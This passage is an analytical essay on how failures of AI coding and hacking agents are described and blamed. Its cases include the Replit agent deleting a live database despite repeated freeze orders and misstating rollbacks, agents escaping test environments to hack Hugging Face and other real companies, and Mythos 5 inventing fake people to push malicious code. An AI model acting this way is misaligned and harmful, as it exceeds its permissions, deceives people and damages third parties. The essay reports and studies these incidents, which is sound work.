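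The word "rogue" falsely implies that proper limits existed and that the agent broke out of them, as a rogue employee breaks away from the rules and supervision that bind colleagues. Replit's agent went against Lemkin's instructions but stayed within its permissions. A reader who sees it called "rogue" may well assume that it bypassed an access control.

A motive also makes an account feel complete. When a bank clerk steals from the till, everybody already knows that clerks handle cash, so the motive is what needs explaining. When an agent fails, readers usually don't know what access it had, and a bad motive can satisfy them before they ask about it.

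### One deletion written four ways

The sentences in the table describe Lemkin's story using four different grammatical subjects. Each sentence fits the public record, except that the only evidence of panic is the text the agent itself produced.

| Subject | The event | What it invites readers to ask | What it invites them to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent panicked, ignored eleven warnings and deleted the live database. | What is wrong with this agent? | Choose another model, or write sterner warnings |
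| The deployer | SaaStr let an agent develop an app on a database of real records, without finding out whether testing could change them. | Why did it use real records so early, and did it have its own copy? | Test with invented records; keep a separate copy |
| The product designer | Replit gave an agent that was still developing an app the power to delete live data, and gave users no way to enforce a freeze. | Why did testing and live use share a database? | Separate the databases; build a mode in which the agent cannot change anything |
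| The user | Lemkin ordered a freeze in the chat and went on working with the agent. | Did he know that the agent could still make changes? | Tell users that a written order is not a lock; close the session during a freeze |

Only the account that focuses on the agent leads to remedies that leave its access unchanged. Sterner warnings are an especially poor remedy, since Lemkin had already sent the agent eleven warnings in capitals.

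An account that focuses on people instead of the agent can also be unfair. The Stack came close to blaming the user when it suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual. He could have closed the session, but Replit offered him no way to discuss plans with the agent without also letting it change things. An account only about Replit would omit that the model received the order to stop and produced the command anyway, which matters to anyone choosing a model. A fair account needs to cover both Replit's role and the agent's actions, without claiming that it panicked, and should probably mention SaaStr's use of real records.

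### The "lie" about recovery

SaaStr lists the agent's false statement about rollbacks under the heading "AI Deception and Hallucination". The next item on its list is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. That could explain the false statement without deceit, because a language model that lacks the facts about a product often produces a confident answer anyway.

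A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to mislead. Nobody has published evidence that the model represented the rollback as available while denying that it was. Outsiders can't check much because Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks the agent lied will sensibly trust it less, but the next user will still get the same wrong answer. Someone who notices the missing documentation can supply it. On 1 August, two weeks after Lemkin's post, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation. The same update redesigned the database pane to make development and live databases easier to tell apart.

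Whether the agent's statement was true also depended on how Replit had built the product. In 2025, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback undid database changes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves databases unchanged by default and does not restore the live database, which requires a separate procedure. The agent was called a "liar" in 2025 for claiming that rollbacks don't cover the live database, but that claim would now be roughly correct.

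### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July, in a post quoted by NDTV. He too made the agent the subject, writing that it had deleted data from the live database. But he added that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", which directs attention to what the product allowed. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how developers try out changes on a development database by default. On 5 September Replit (2025) added a Plan mode, which Masad had described as a way to discuss strategy without risking the code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

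None of these changes was meant to make the agent calmer or more honest. That is fairly good evidence of what the deletion depended on, but it isn't conclusive, because Replit does not train Claude and would naturally change what it controlled.

Separating the development and production databases inconvenienced users, and not all of them wanted it. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum that evidently predates the change, people asked for separate databases and learned that Replit had no direct support for them. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who understood the reasons for the change still found it "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Another user suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the condition that Lemkin ran into. If an agent then deleted the data, the user's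 role would deserve more weight than it did in his case.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

A language model writes an explanation like any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the text it has received. After a deletion, that text includes the user's accusation. "Why did you ignore me and destroy my data?" assumes the agent is at fault, so a likely reply is an apology with a human-sounding reason. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology to Replit's support staff.

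A model can apologise for something that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer opened a new conversation and told ChatGPT that it had once urged her to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for relying too heavily on "superficial traits". When she made the less absurd complaint that it had told her to plant radishes too late, it apologised again and explained the reasoning behind advice it had never given.

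Lemkin's agent could report its earlier commands correctly if they were still part of the text that the model received, much as a person could by reading a log. But then an investigator should read the log, and a log of commands does not record panic. Another line in the confession looks wrong. According to Fortune, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", when the project was nine days old. Some of the records may have been older than the app, but this is also the sort of thing that people write after losing data.

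*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes an explanation that is plausible to its readers from one that is faithful to the process that produced the decision. People's explanations can fail in the same way. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people gave convincing but false reasons for preferring one item to another. Accident investigators therefore have good reason to check a pilot's memory against the flight recorder.

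*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models judge the age of writers, then told them the truth and asked each to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages that the researchers read, it was criticising its own reasoning. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. Accepting fault may well have been right in most of these sessions, but if a model almost never blames the set-up, an investigator can learn very little from the fact that it didn't.

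A confession is evidence only so far as it is more likely when it is true than when it is false. In terms of odds:

odds after the confession = odds before × P(confession if true) ÷ P(confession if false)

*Did you lie?* (2026) gives some figures for how often models falsely confess. Researchers asked three models about habits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four such habits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. If we generously assume that a guilty model always confesses, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 5 when the false-confession rate is 20%, and by 40 when it is 2.5%. A confession is therefore much stronger evidence from some models than from others. These rates rest on only 40 questions per habit, and none of the three models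 was Claude. The questions also concerned general habits, not the cause of one accident, and a model might falsely confess more often to an angry customer.

Models' explanations of their own answers do carry information, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to related questions. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them, compared with about 15% for two small models. But explaining an answer to a set question is easier than explaining a long session that ended in a deletion and an accusation.

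An investigator can therefore use a confession as a list of leads and check its claims about commands and rules against the logs and the instructions. Claims about feelings and motives should stay out of the findings unless something else supports them. The same applies to the PocketOS confession, which Live Science quoted in the title *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

### The dispute over "rogue"

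By the summer of 2026, critics were objecting to the word "rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, called it convenient for technology companies, because the public is less likely to notice human responsibility if it believes that agents act autonomously. He also objected to saying that models "escape" and "hallucinate" rather than "malfunction". Wood, a lawyer, argues in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* that the phrase turns decisions about design, access, monitoring and containment into a story about a machine's personality.

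Much of the argument concerns agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, which broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* sets out what the word leaves out:

- OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms for the test.
- No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in messages to one another came from this group.
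- The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a server that did, because they needed it to fetch software.
- OpenAI did not monitor the run.

Each of these points leads to a decision that somebody at OpenAI could explain.

Writing about OpenAI agents that got into Australian and American government databases, Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that "rogue" means independently deciding to do something prohibited, and that nothing known about these incidents suggests the agents' actions were prohibited. His evidence for this is thin. He relies largely on a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of the agents' internet access, and the post does not describe their instructions. In the Hugging Face case, at least, there are signs of a limit. Cybernetic Forests quotes a message in which one agent called hacking outside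 systems "outside intended scope" but recommended continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

Higgins also thinks OpenAI had an easy solution, which was to tell its agents to find the information without accessing private servers. In the Replit case, Lemkin gave the agent that kind of instruction eleven times, and it wasn't enough. Wood calls the Hugging Face agent "perfectly obedient" to a flawed objective, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said of an Anthropic case that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. The critics are right about what "rogue" hides, but describing an agent as obedient hides the fact that instructions are an unreliable way to control it.

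The main reply to the critics is that plain mechanical language is often worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026) that it is "extremely hard" to talk about the Hugging Face incident without anthropomorphic words. Freire and colleagues summarise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's general defence of such language. Saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is a more practical way to predict its next move than tracing its calculations. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and it does not require believing that the program really wants anything. Seth prefers to compare agents with water flowing down a slope. His comparison usefully discourages people from attributing feelings to agents, but it would not have helped OpenAI's staff predict that agents stuck on a task would look for the answers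 in another company's systems.

Describing an agent as having goals or feelings does no harm when it helps people predict what the agent will do and the writer also explains what allowed the agent to do it. "The agents were trying to complete the test, and OpenAI had left them a route to the internet" meets both conditions. Such a description can also make human carelessness easier to see. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that across dozens of breaches, agents had improvised ways to reach objectives that humans had set. A company that knows this about its agents has less excuse for leaving a route open. Saying that an agent "panicked" does not meet the conditions, because it gives people no prediction they could check and suggests that the agent would have been safe if it had stayed calm.

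The effect of saying an agent "lied" depends on when someone says it. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argues that a blunt warning protects people better than a debate about terminology. Lemkin's experience supports this argument. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he had understood this earlier, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them. The word makes users check what the agent tells them if they hear it before a failure, but after the failure, in the story of the rollback, it drew attention away from the documentation Replit had not given the agent.

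## Asking who is telling the story and whom it protects

Critics of the word "rogue" want human decisions put back into the story. A company can satisfy them by blaming a person who had little control over what happened. Before accepting an account of an agent failure, it is therefore worth asking:

1. Who is telling the story?
2. Which person or component does it blame?
3. Who or what does that protect?
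4. Which facts does it leave out?

Listing the conditions that made the harm possible helps answer the fourth question, because it shows which conditions the story leaves out. The third question needs some care. The people who know most about a failure usually built, sold or ran the agent, so almost every narrator has something to protect. Such a narrator may still be right, and knowing what they have to protect mainly helps an investigator guess which facts are missing.

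### The Kiro outage, as employees and Amazon describe it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and its own engineers use it. In mid-December, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, stopped working in part of mainland China.

In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, four people familiar with the matter said an interruption at Amazon lasted 13 hours. It began after engineers let the AI agent Kiro make some changes, and Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI.

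| | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "brief" interruption; no comment on whether Kiro deleted anything |
| The cause | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" | User error; the AI tool's involvement was a "coincidence" |
| Permissions | AI tools got the same permissions as the person operating them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
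| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro requests authorisation by default |
| Scope | Small, but "entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| A second incident | An earlier outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |
| Afterwards | | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems, and staff training |

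These accounts disagree mainly about which condition should be called the cause. Both include an engineer using Kiro with more access than the job needed. As TechTarget notes in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment.

The employees have interests of their own. Some doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, while the company was tracking whether 80% of its developers used AI for coding every week. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon also steered engineers towards Kiro when many would have preferred outside tools such as Claude Code. Still, the senior AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable was criticising how colleagues had used the agent, rather than describing a machine out of control.

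### What Amazon's reply leaves open

Amazon's figure of one region in 39 makes the outage sound tiny, but the failure affected half of AWS's regions in mainland China. AWS has only two there, according to the company's statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Ars Technica exaggerated the outage when it republished Rosner-Uddin's Financial Times story as *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), since almost all of AWS had kept running.

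Amazon's denial of a second outage covers only AWS. The company had earlier told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", conceding that there were two incidents, and said that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the newspaper put the incident in the wrong part of the company, but an AI tool may still have been involved.

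Amazon also said that Kiro by default requests authorisation "before taking any action". AWS's documentation doesn't quite support this. *Autopilot*, last updated on 18 December 2025, describes a default mode in which Kiro can change code and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". *Privacy and security*, from August 2026, explains that in this mode file changes take effect at once, while commands need approval unless the user has put them on a trusted list.

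Deleting a cloud environment would probably require running a command. If the August rules already applied in December, somebody either approved the deletion or had told Kiro to trust commands of that kind. But Amazon's engineers may have used a different version or different settings. Publishing the session log would show which of these happened.

The phrase "misconfigured access controls" also leaves out who configured them. In cloud computing, a *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that "an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon has not said whether the engineer set those permissions. If someone else did, and the engineer was among those who expected them to be narrower, the engineer's mistake was trusting a colleague's work.

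Outsiders have tried to fill the gaps. Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's system for building and replacing sets of cloud resources, to tear down and replace a live environment. In an earlier article, which LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes, he wrote only that this "seems" to be what happened, and that he had pieced it together from Reddit posts, comments and Amazon's own statement. He added that the user was in the live environment by mistake. His version may be correct, and it would partly support Amazon, since CloudFormation often replaces things this way. But it is a guess, and within a month he was presenting it as fact.

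### How "human error" repeats the problem

Amazon is right that permissions matter, and it avoids the mistake of ending its explanation with the agent, but it ends with the engineer instead. As in Elish's cases, this account protects the technology and blames the nearest human. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this account, because it sells Kiro to the same customers who were reading about the outage.

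Correcting "the agent went rogue" to "it was human error" can therefore repeat the original problem by blaming an engineer for decisions that others may have made. The engineer did not necessarily choose the role's permissions, and did not decide that AI tools should get an operator's full access or that this change could go ahead without a second reviewer. These look like decisions about how AWS works, and "user error" describes none of them. The word "user" also suggests a customer's mistake, but here the user was an Amazon employee. Amazon both developed and deployed the product, and all the relevant human decisions were made inside the company.

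Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems. In her view, the problem existed before anyone opened Kiro. AWS's new rule on peer review also suggests this, because it shows that AWS could require a second person's approval. The rule doesn't prove negligence, since a company may sensibly add a safeguard after an honest mistake. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

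Amazon also argued that the same error could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made it but didn't. Both are correct. The excessive permissions would have been dangerous whoever used them, but that does not make the agent's involvement a coincidence, especially if its operators had left it to work unattended.

In March 2026 Amazon defended itself in much the same way after several outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note whose list of contributing factors included "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had removed the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting.

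Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". The advice and the outdated wiki page were plainly both part of the cause. Amazon also admitted in the same statement that "our systems allowed" the engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. That admission is more useful because engineers can fix the systems, but they will always follow bad advice sometimes.

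Incident databases can preserve one side of such a dispute. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Its AI-generated summary lists AWS among the services that failed and attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AWS was involved or that AI wrote any of the code. The entry is dated 10 March, the day before Amazon's reply.

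### Approving more than anyone can check

Even an engineer who approves every step may have little real control. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, separate two things that people tend to assume go together. *Authority* is the formal right to trigger a decision. *Capacity* is being able, in the time available, to work out what a decision rests on, what it will do and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. They define a *responsibility vacuum* as a decision that goes ahead although nobody has both:

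Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ for every E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Here D is the decision and E is any person or other entity that might answer for it.

Romanchuk and Bondar expect responsibility vacuums to appear when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand each change and has six hours a day, enough for 18 changes. If agents produce 90 changes a day, the reviewer has four minutes for each. They argue that once the number of changes exceeds a reviewer's capacity by some factor, which varies between workplaces, reviewers stop basing their approvals on understanding. They approve a change because the automatic tests passed, and the records look the same as if they had read the code.

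They argue that adding more tests may make this worse, because a reviewer who is short of time will look at the test results instead of the code. After a failure, investigators find no one who understood the change. The reviewer relied on the tests, some of the tests relied on the agent's report that it had finished, and the software coordinating the agents had checked only that the report existed.

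Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, with schematic examples and no data. They assert that review collapses at a threshold but don't show that it collapses rather than gradually getting worse. There is some evidence that people approve work they haven't checked. SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers for a report that TechTarget cites, and found that about 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool, so it benefits from that finding. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

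Amazon's Kiro team presents quick approval as a success. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. In under 14 minutes, an agent diagnosed the problem, ruled out the competing explanations and recommended what to do. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and typed a one-sentence instruction to act on it. Nearly 97% of this agent's actions only read data, so it is far less dangerous than one that can delete an environment. But an engineer woken in the middle of the night can't repeat all the checks behind such a diagnosis, and if it is wrong, the engineer will still have given the instruction.

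The December outage only partly fits the theory. Employees described too little approval rather than too much, and nobody has published how many changes the engineers were handling. But Amazon's own explanation suggests that anyone asked to approve Kiro's command would have lacked the capacity to judge its danger. They would have needed to know what the role allowed, and Amazon says it allowed more than expected.

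The theory is also a reason to doubt the remedy, mandatory peer review. Review adds a second person with authority, but it helps only if that person has time to understand the change. Amazon's 80% target for AI use probably raises G. Job cuts may lower H, and engineers told the Financial Times that cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

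Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they conclude that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" beyond the threshold. Somebody decides how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ, and that person can understand the choice even if no reviewer can understand each change. Their first remedy is to slow the agents to a pace at which people can check their changes. The alternatives are to make someone answerable for whole batches of changes, or to let the system act alone and treat the results as the organisation's liability. These are all management decisions, so an investigator who finds a meaningless approval should ask who set the agents' pace.

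### Whether narrators protect what they sell

*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a talk by Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. She defined "accountability laundering" as companies being able to avoid blame by saying, "Well, I don't know. I mean, the algorithm did it." Amazon, by contrast, said that the algorithm didn't do it.

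Crawford's other description, which Ahmed also quotes, fits the case better. She compared the search for a responsible party to a shell game, in which suspicion moves between the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user, and each can say that nobody knows yet. She wants companies to audit the whole process and show what went wrong and who was responsible. This would be unusually easy for Amazon, because it filled almost all of those roles and wrote an internal postmortem.

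Cases like this suggest the hypothesis that narrators direct blame away from whatever they sell or control. Crane, who had bought services from Cursor and Railway, blamed both for the loss of his database. Air Canada, which sells flights, not chatbots, suggested to a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Amazon fits the hypothesis only in part. It blamed its engineers' permissions, which it controls as fully as it controls Kiro, so its case supports the idea that companies protect what they sell, but not that they protect everything they control.

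Several accounts don't fit this pattern. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the live site and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Nolan reports that Grigorev blamed himself rather than Anthropic, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

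Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, also blamed herself after an OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox in February 2026. She had told it to confirm before acting, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. She said she had made a "rookie mistake" by testing the agent on a small practice inbox and then using it on her real one, which was too large for the instruction to keep working. Her account was honest, but it leaves out why the product let a safety instruction stop working as the inbox grew and gave her no way to stop the agent remotely. The four questions are just as useful when the narrators put themselves in the moral crumple zone.

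OpenAI's case is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the *New York Times* ran the headline "OpenAI says its models went rogue and attacked a digital library", as quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*. The word "rogue" may have been the newspaper's, but OpenAI did name its own models as the attackers. According to Wood, the company also disclosed the relaxed safeguards. A company whose main aim was to protect its product would not have said either of these things.

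The hypothesis is perhaps too easy to rescue. OpenAI may benefit when people believe its models are powerful enough to be dangerous, or the word "rogue" may protect the staff who ran the test. But if a company that defends its product and a company that blames its product both count as support, the hypothesis predicts nothing. A more cautious version is that the audience affects what a company says. Before someone edited it, Amazon's briefing note for its own engineers was franker about AI than the company's public statements.

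A handful of cases cannot establish any of this. These incidents became well known because somebody posted about them or a journalist investigated, and a company that quietly accepts the blame makes less news. A fairer test would compare how the same company explains failures with and without an agent. Quinn does this informally. He cannot recall AWS ever publishing a blog post to demand a correction over an ordinary outage, yet it did so twice in three weeks once reporters mentioned AI. This is suggestive, but it rests on one critic's memory, and Amazon may have been reacting to reporting it considered false rather than to the mention of AI. Researchers would need a larger set of incidents whose causes were established independently of the people telling the story.

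## Testing whether the agent's own behaviour was a cause

An investigator who looks only for human decisions can miss a fault in the model. PocketOS can move its token, but if Claude Opus 4.6 tends to use any credential it finds, every other company that runs the model has the same problem. Those companies won't learn about it from a report that blames only one badly stored token. Such a report is also convenient for the company that trained the model, much as "the agent went rogue" is convenient for the deployer. Sometimes a model's learned behaviour is the main thing that went wrong, and an investigator needs some way to tell.

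### Replacing the agent and keeping its permissions

A *substitution test* keeps the permissions, the task and the safeguards as they were, and puts something else in the agent's place. If the harm disappears, the agent's behaviour made a difference. For an agent A and a substitute B:

effect of A's behaviour = P(harm | A, same permissions and task) − P(harm | B, same permissions and task)

The result of replacing the agent depends on the substitute. If the harm still happens with a fixed script, which does only what somebody wrote in advance, the permissions and the task were enough to produce it. Substituting another model shows whether the behaviour is peculiar to the original one. Substituting a careful person with the same access and information shows what a deployer could expect from somebody competent.

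At PocketOS, a script for correcting the test credentials would have hit the mismatch and stopped. A careful engineer might have found the token, but would have checked what was on the volume before deleting it. So the agent's behaviour made a difference there. It also made a difference in Lemkin's case, because an engineer would not have needed eleven warnings. It may not have mattered in the loss of Alexey Grigorev's website, because his setup mistake might well have led a script running the same clean-up to destroy the site too. Amazon claims that any developer tool could have caused the Kiro outage, but outsiders can't check this without the session log.

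A company can also run these thought experiments as real tests. It can build a copy of its system with invented data, give the agent the same token and request, repeat this many times, and then do the same with other models.

An investigator should also ask whether the failure would have happened with the same agent but different permissions. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would also have prevented the deletion, so both the agent's behaviour and the token were causes in Porter and colleagues' sense, though the test does not show how to divide the blame between them.

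### What the test can miss

A single run is weak evidence of how an agent typically behaves. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may delete a database in one run and ask permission in the next. Even a long series of runs without a deletion doesn't rule out the behaviour. An agent that deletes the database in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so.

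A substitute may also be harmless only because it is less capable. A weak model that can't work out how to send the deletion command will leave the database alone, however careless it is. If a second model would have done the same damage, the first one's behaviour is still a cause of what happened, and the deployer learns only that switching to the second model won't help.

### Anthropic's three intrusions and Seth's claim

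On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model in each test had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests.

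Anil Seth was apparently talking about these intrusions when he said, in an interview that Ahmed quotes, that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He is right about the early part of each run. A human tester with the same briefing would probably have attacked whatever they found, because such exercises often include realistic targets. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, so a fixed script aimed at that name might also have reached the real company.

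But the three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written beforehand that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned that the internet it could see was staged, partly because the date was 2026.
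- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Nobody told Opus 4.7 to keep attacking a company it had recognised as real. The research model had the same false briefing and stopped, so the briefing alone doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic also writes that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test. Seth's description therefore fits how the runs began much better than how two of them ended.

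The evidence is thin, though. The models faced three different scenarios, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The intrusions took place in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Interpreting that as a rate of misbehaviour would require knowing how many of the other runs came across a real system.

Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' training to behave as people intend. This conclusion suits a company that sells the models, although Anthropic also published the evidence against it. It fairly describes the false briefing but doesn't adequately describe what Opus 4.7 did after recognising that its target was real.

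### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally came closer to a real substitution test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten attempts, agents went outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

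| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models had the same freedom, and Mythos 5 misused it in about a fifth of its attempts. This suggests its behaviour made a difference. However, the attempts were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The zero in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models that misbehaved in 6% of attempts would still have about a one in fifteen chance of showing no misbehaviour in 44 attempts. Some of the five models may also have lacked the skill.

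In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than the other models did, the comparison is unfair to it. But AISI adds that the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI writes that it had never seen such behaviour so clearly "without specific prompting". As a general description of agent failures, this conflicts with Seth's claim. But the two don't directly contradict each other, because Seth was discussing Anthropic's tests and probably spoke before AISI published. AISI's staff set a hacking task, gave the agents internet access, removed the filters and did not forbid them to deceive people, but nobody told an agent to invent a reviewer. So people chose the goal and the permissions, while the method came from the model's learned behaviour.

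Seth's phrase "doing what human beings told them to do" describes the agents' goal but leaves out their method. AISI's phrase describes the method accurately, but readers can easily take it to mean more than it does. Out-Law's headline, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, shortens it to "unprompted", which could suggest that the agents started hacking without being given a hacking task. AISI's full wording describes the fake identities better than Seth's does.

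Willison (2026) found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. This is a good argument that AISI should have foreseen trouble, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour made no difference. Five other models had the same freedom and did nothing similar. AISI partly accepts the criticism. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

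AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. This makes it unclear which fault the agent has. A model that will deceive people it knows are real has a worse fault than one that will deceive people it thinks are characters in an exercise, although both can do the same damage.

### Hugging Face and the "assigned objective"

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists the human choices behind the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI set an offensive task, reduced the models' refusals and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben thinks "went rogue" misplaces accountability because, on the evidence he had, the system "did not abandon its assigned objective".

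Two detailed accounts appeared later, both on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

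The agents were instructed to use one particular flaw in a program and warned that any other method would fail. A fixed script would have tried that flaw and stopped, and a professional tester would have known that Hugging Face had not agreed to an attack. Some of the agents refused. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Since the agents that refused were in the same evaluations, access alone did not produce the attack.

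About 700 agents took part, coordinating through an improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The evidence for this is the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. This is better evidence than a confession written in reply to an accusation, but it may not reflect what produced the action.

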